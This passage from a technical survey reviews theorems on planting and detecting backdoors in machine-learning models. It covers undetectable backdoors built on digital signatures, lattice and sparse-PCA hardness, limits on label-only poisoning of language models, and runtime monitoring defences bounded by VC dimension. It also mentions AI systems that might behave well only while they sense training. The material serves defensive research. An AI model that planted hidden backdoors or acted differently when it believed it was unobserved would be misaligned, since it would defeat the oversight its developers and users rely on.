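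Their black-box theorem applies to any classifier. An efficient tester who can query both the original and the backdoored model has only a negligible probability of finding an input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge one.

A black-box tester sees only the model's answers. If none of the tester's queries is an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, both models give exactly the same answers, and the tester must reach the same verdict about both. This holds even if the tester sends a million queries and chooses each one based on earlier answers. The rule of three applies only to testers who sample from a fixed source, but this theorem also applies to those who search adaptively. Trying every possible input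 would eventually reveal the difference, but not in any feasible time.

Catching an attack doesn't help much either, because even a tester who can request backdoored versions of chosen inputs cannot create a new backdoored input alone. The bank could block each fraudulent application it discovers and still fail to recognise the next. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that these backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent.

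The black-box theorem does not apply to testers who can read the weights. For these white-box testers, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be undetectable in two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer. Both begin with a layer of random numbers. The attacker tampers only with those numbers and runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. No efficient tester can detect the tampering, even with the weights and the training data. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE would find no poisoned examples because the training data contains none.

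The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for the one-layer networks assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group in a large random graph.

The attacker needs to control the random numbers, so a client could supply them and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. Such proofs currently take far more computation than the training itself, and they help little when the client is paying for the company's expertise in deciding how to train.

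### Pretrained image classifiers

Deep networks trained on real data are harder to analyze theoretically, because nobody can write down the probability distribution of their weights. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) therefore construct a distribution of models without backdoors for comparison. They add random noise to some of a trained classifier's weights, but too little to change most of its answers. They argue that a sound detector has to call the noisy copy clean because it behaves like the original.

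The theorem compares this noisy copy with a backdoored model that has the same kind of noise. It covers image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. As these layers become wider, the advantage of any efficient white-box tester shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that "sparse PCA" is hard. In this problem, a tester must decide whether samples of random noise vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

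The theorem does not quantify the advantage for a network of any particular size. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic kind, partly because some algorithms solve sparse PCA faster than exhaustive search, though still not efficiently.

They tested the attack on three kinds of network and three image datasets. Neural Cleanse and two other scanners that search for triggers had an average advantage of 0.12. But an ordinary accuracy test might have done better. In the six combinations that used convolutional networks, the backdoor lowered average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.1 percentage points, while noise alone changed it by at most 0.2. A tester who knew the original network's accuracy could often have told a backdoored network from one with only noise added by counting mistakes. These networks were evidently too small for the guarantee to hold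 in full. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so an accuracy test would have been less effective on them.

A defender with the original weights can also detect more than one might conclude from the theorem. The theorem is about distinguishing harmless noise from noise that hides a backdoor, but ordinary distribution of a model adds no noise. Comparing the model with its declared base, as Microsoft recommends, would therefore reveal that the weights had been changed, though not for what purpose.

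### Backdoors that unlimited computing cannot reveal

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a white-box result that holds against testers with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a table of random numbers from a bell curve. It compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*, and training never changes it.
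- In the remaining layers, a small change in the input cannot cause a very large change in the output, and a large change in the input cannot have almost no effect.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is then about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers (*n*) into 100 (*m*), the distance is about 0.01, and the best possible tester is right about 50.5% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also give an efficient test with roughly this advantage, so the distance cannot be much smaller for their attack.

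An attacker who holds the secret can turn any input into a different one that produces almost the same output. A system that compares images by their representations could then wrongly match the two. This attack is more limited than making a model write insecure code, because the attacker cannot choose an arbitrary payload.

A tester with unlimited computing power could find such a pair of inputs by exhaustive search. But honestly trained models of this kind also contain such pairs, so finding one doesn't show that anybody planted it. The attacker knows where to find them, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that nobody else can find them efficiently, provided that certain lattice problems are hard. The backdoor's undetectability does not depend on that assumption.

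Bogdanov and colleagues report that an earlier white-box backdoor, in Goldwasser and colleagues' random Fourier feature models, does not give the attacker this exclusive power, because someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those found with the key.

Few ordinary networks meet the three conditions. Most train their first layer, and the widely used ReLU function turns every negative number into zero, so quite different inputs can produce the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect their result extends to other random compressing layers but have not proved it.

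Kalavasis and colleagues proved that backdoors in language models can be undetectable, but their proof requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, which are programs scrambled so that nobody can work out how they function. Ordinary training is not designed to produce such models, and known obfuscation methods are too slow to use in practice.

### When the attacker controls only the labels

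All of these attackers control the finished model or the random numbers used to train it, but someone who leaves poisoned documents on the web controls neither. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that this restriction matters.

The theorem concerns the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. In the "Quartz ledger:" example, an input is a trigger if it contains that phrase. Other rules might depend on writing style or on a combination of many words, and could cover an unlimited number of inputs. Kaneko asks whether an attacker could plant a rule that only the attacker can apply, just as only the holder of a key can sign a message.

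This is impossible if information about the rule enters training only through the labels of the examples. Suppose the attacker trains a model on a sample *S*, in which each input is labelled as a trigger or not. If the attack succeeds, the backdoor fires on new triggers and stays dormant on other inputs. Checking whether it fires is therefore a way to classify inputs by the secret rule:

$$
h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x),
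$$

where *B* is 1 if the payload appears and 0 otherwise. If the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and fires by mistake on 2% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, this classifier is wrong 6% of the time.

A defender with a labelled sample of the same size and from the same source can run the same training and obtain an equally good classifier. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the attack would then fail too. A secret key does not help either, because information about it enters the training process only through the labels.

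#### A rule that could be learned and one that could not

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products and divided the sum by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

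With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both groups of models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

The models trained on the hard rule still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly. They had memorised many of the lists without learning the rule. An attacker could presumably use the memorised triggers, but under Kaneko's definition a backdoor is installed only if it also works on new triggers.

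#### What the defender has to know already

In Kaneko's work, a defender needs as many labelled observations as the attacker used, including examples of real triggers. Souly and colleagues implanted backdoors with 250 poisoned documents. A defender facing a similar but dormant backdoor has no triggered examples. A defender with the weights can use the model to label inputs, but still needs to recognise the payload and find inputs that set it off.

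In one experiment, Kaneko replaced the true labels with ones obtained by searching the backdoored model for triggers, and gave the search the exact payload. The backdoor fired only when a prompt contained every string in a secret set. When the set had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with the true labels. When it had ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

The theorem is therefore most useful after an attack has been discovered. A defender who has collected enough triggers can learn the general rule and block new triggers, which is impossible with the signature-based backdoors. Kaneko states that the results do not cover detecting whether a backdoor is present, finding a single trigger or removing the backdoor.

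The theorem also does not cover attackers who design the training inputs themselves to carry information about the rule. This appears to exclude the attack by Saha and colleagues, who adjusted correctly labelled images to resemble triggered ones inside the network. The theorem does cover the usual poisoning attacks on language models, in which the attacker pairs triggered prompts with bad answers.

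### Judging a single input

A defender who monitors a running model has an easier task than one who inspects the model in advance, because the monitor examines the triggered input itself. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a different game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function *f*, which answers 0 or 1 to each input.
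2. The referee draws a trigger *x*\* at random from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\*. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender has a complete description of the function but not the original to compare it with. Both functions must belong to a class that the players know, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

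The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose both functions after learning the trigger, the honest and backdoored cases could look identical. For example, *f* might answer 1 only on the trigger, and *f*\* only on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would receive a function that answers 1 on a single random input and an unrelated random input to judge, so the defender could only guess.

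#### How VC dimension sets the limit

The result depends on how flexible the class of functions is, as measured by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, *d*. This is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is at least *t*, and 0 otherwise" have a VC dimension of 1. A single number can get either answer, depending on *t*, but no *t* gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. A class with a VC dimension of 1,000 can label some set of 1,000 points in all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ways.

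A flexible class lets the attacker change the answer on one input and leave the others alone. In a rigid class, changing one answer usually means changing many, and the limit *ε* forbids that. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of winning against the best attacker satisfies

$$
\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\,1-15d\varepsilon\right)\;\le\;P_{\text{win}}\;\le\;\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\,1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\right).
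$$

Detection is therefore reliable when the product *dε* is small. For a VC dimension of 1,000, the limits are:

| Share of inputs changed, *ε* | *dε* | The best defender wins at least | And at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 50% | about 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 98.5% | 99.95% |

Rarer triggers make a backdoor harder to find by sampling, but they make this defender's task easier. The monitor receives the triggered input however rare it is, so a small *ε* restricts only the attacker.

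The proof describes a defence that achieves the 85% in the middle row. The defender predicts the suspect function's answer on the input in question from its answers on 20,000 random inputs. The chance that this sample contains any changed input is at most 20,000/100,000, or 20%. If it contains none, the defender is in effect learning the original function, and the prediction is wrong at most about 5% of the time. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer. The 5% is an average over random inputs, so an attacker who can choose the trigger could pick one on which the prediction tends to fail.

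#### From possible to practical

This defence can take exponential time, so it is impractical for large problems. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists for any class that can be learned efficiently from examples. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size, provided that secure obfuscation is possible and that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under these assumptions, an attacker can scramble the backdoored circuit so that even a defender who has the trigger cannot tell that it is backdoored.

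Defending a decision tree takes particularly little computation when all inputs are equally likely. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. Changing the answer on very few inputs requires a long series of tests to single them out, so the defender only has to count the tests applied to each input. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a permitted error rate of 10%, the defender would reject any input that takes 14 or more distinct tests. The guarantee holds if the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 100 million.

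This defence examines how the function computed its output, which is also the goal of mechanistic anomaly detection for neural networks. Nobody has found a comparable rule for large networks, where a long or unusual computation can be harmless.

The general limits are of little use for such networks. If a network's class had a VC dimension of one billion, the guarantee would beat guessing only for backdoors that changed fewer than one answer in 30 billion. Detection could be easier in practice, because the limits cover every function the network could represent and ordinary training may reach only some of them. It could also be harder, because real attackers choose their triggers rather than picking them at random. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for AI systems that might behave well only while they detect signs of training, and they acknowledge that nothing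 would make the trigger random in that case either.

### Why the results do not conflict

Some of these theorems rule out detection and others guarantee it, but they describe different attackers and defenders:

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | The finished model | Queries | No efficient tester can find an input on which the answers differ |
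| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Random numbers in two simple kinds of model | Weights and training data | No efficient test works |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The last layers of an image classifier | Weights | No efficient test works once the layers are wide enough |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing | No test does much better than guessing |
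| Kaneko | Labels in the training data | As many labelled observations as the attacker used | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule |
| Christiano and colleagues | The whole function, but not the choice of trigger | The function, one input to judge and unlimited computing | Detection is reliable if *dε* is small |

Kaneko's defender can reconstruct a rule that Goldwasser and colleagues' tester could not, because the defender has examples of triggers and the attacker had only the labels to work with. Similarly, unlimited computing power is enough for Christiano and colleagues' defender but not for Bogdanov and colleagues' tester, who must judge the model without ever receiving a triggered input.

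None of the theorems establishes whether a defender who has a model's weights but no triggers can detect a backdoor the model learned from poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that such backdoors are probably detectable, citing spectral defences as evidence. This evidence is weak because those defences need the training data and often miss the poison even when they have it.

Khilar presents weight reading as a practical example of Kaneko's claim, because it recovered triggers that were installed by fine-tuning on poisoned data. But weight reading uses no labelled triggers, so Kaneko's theorem doesn't explain why it worked or guarantee that it will work elsewhere. Adaptive attackers defeated weight reading, but this shows only that one test can fail against a poisoned model. It is still an open question whether every efficient test could fail in the same way.
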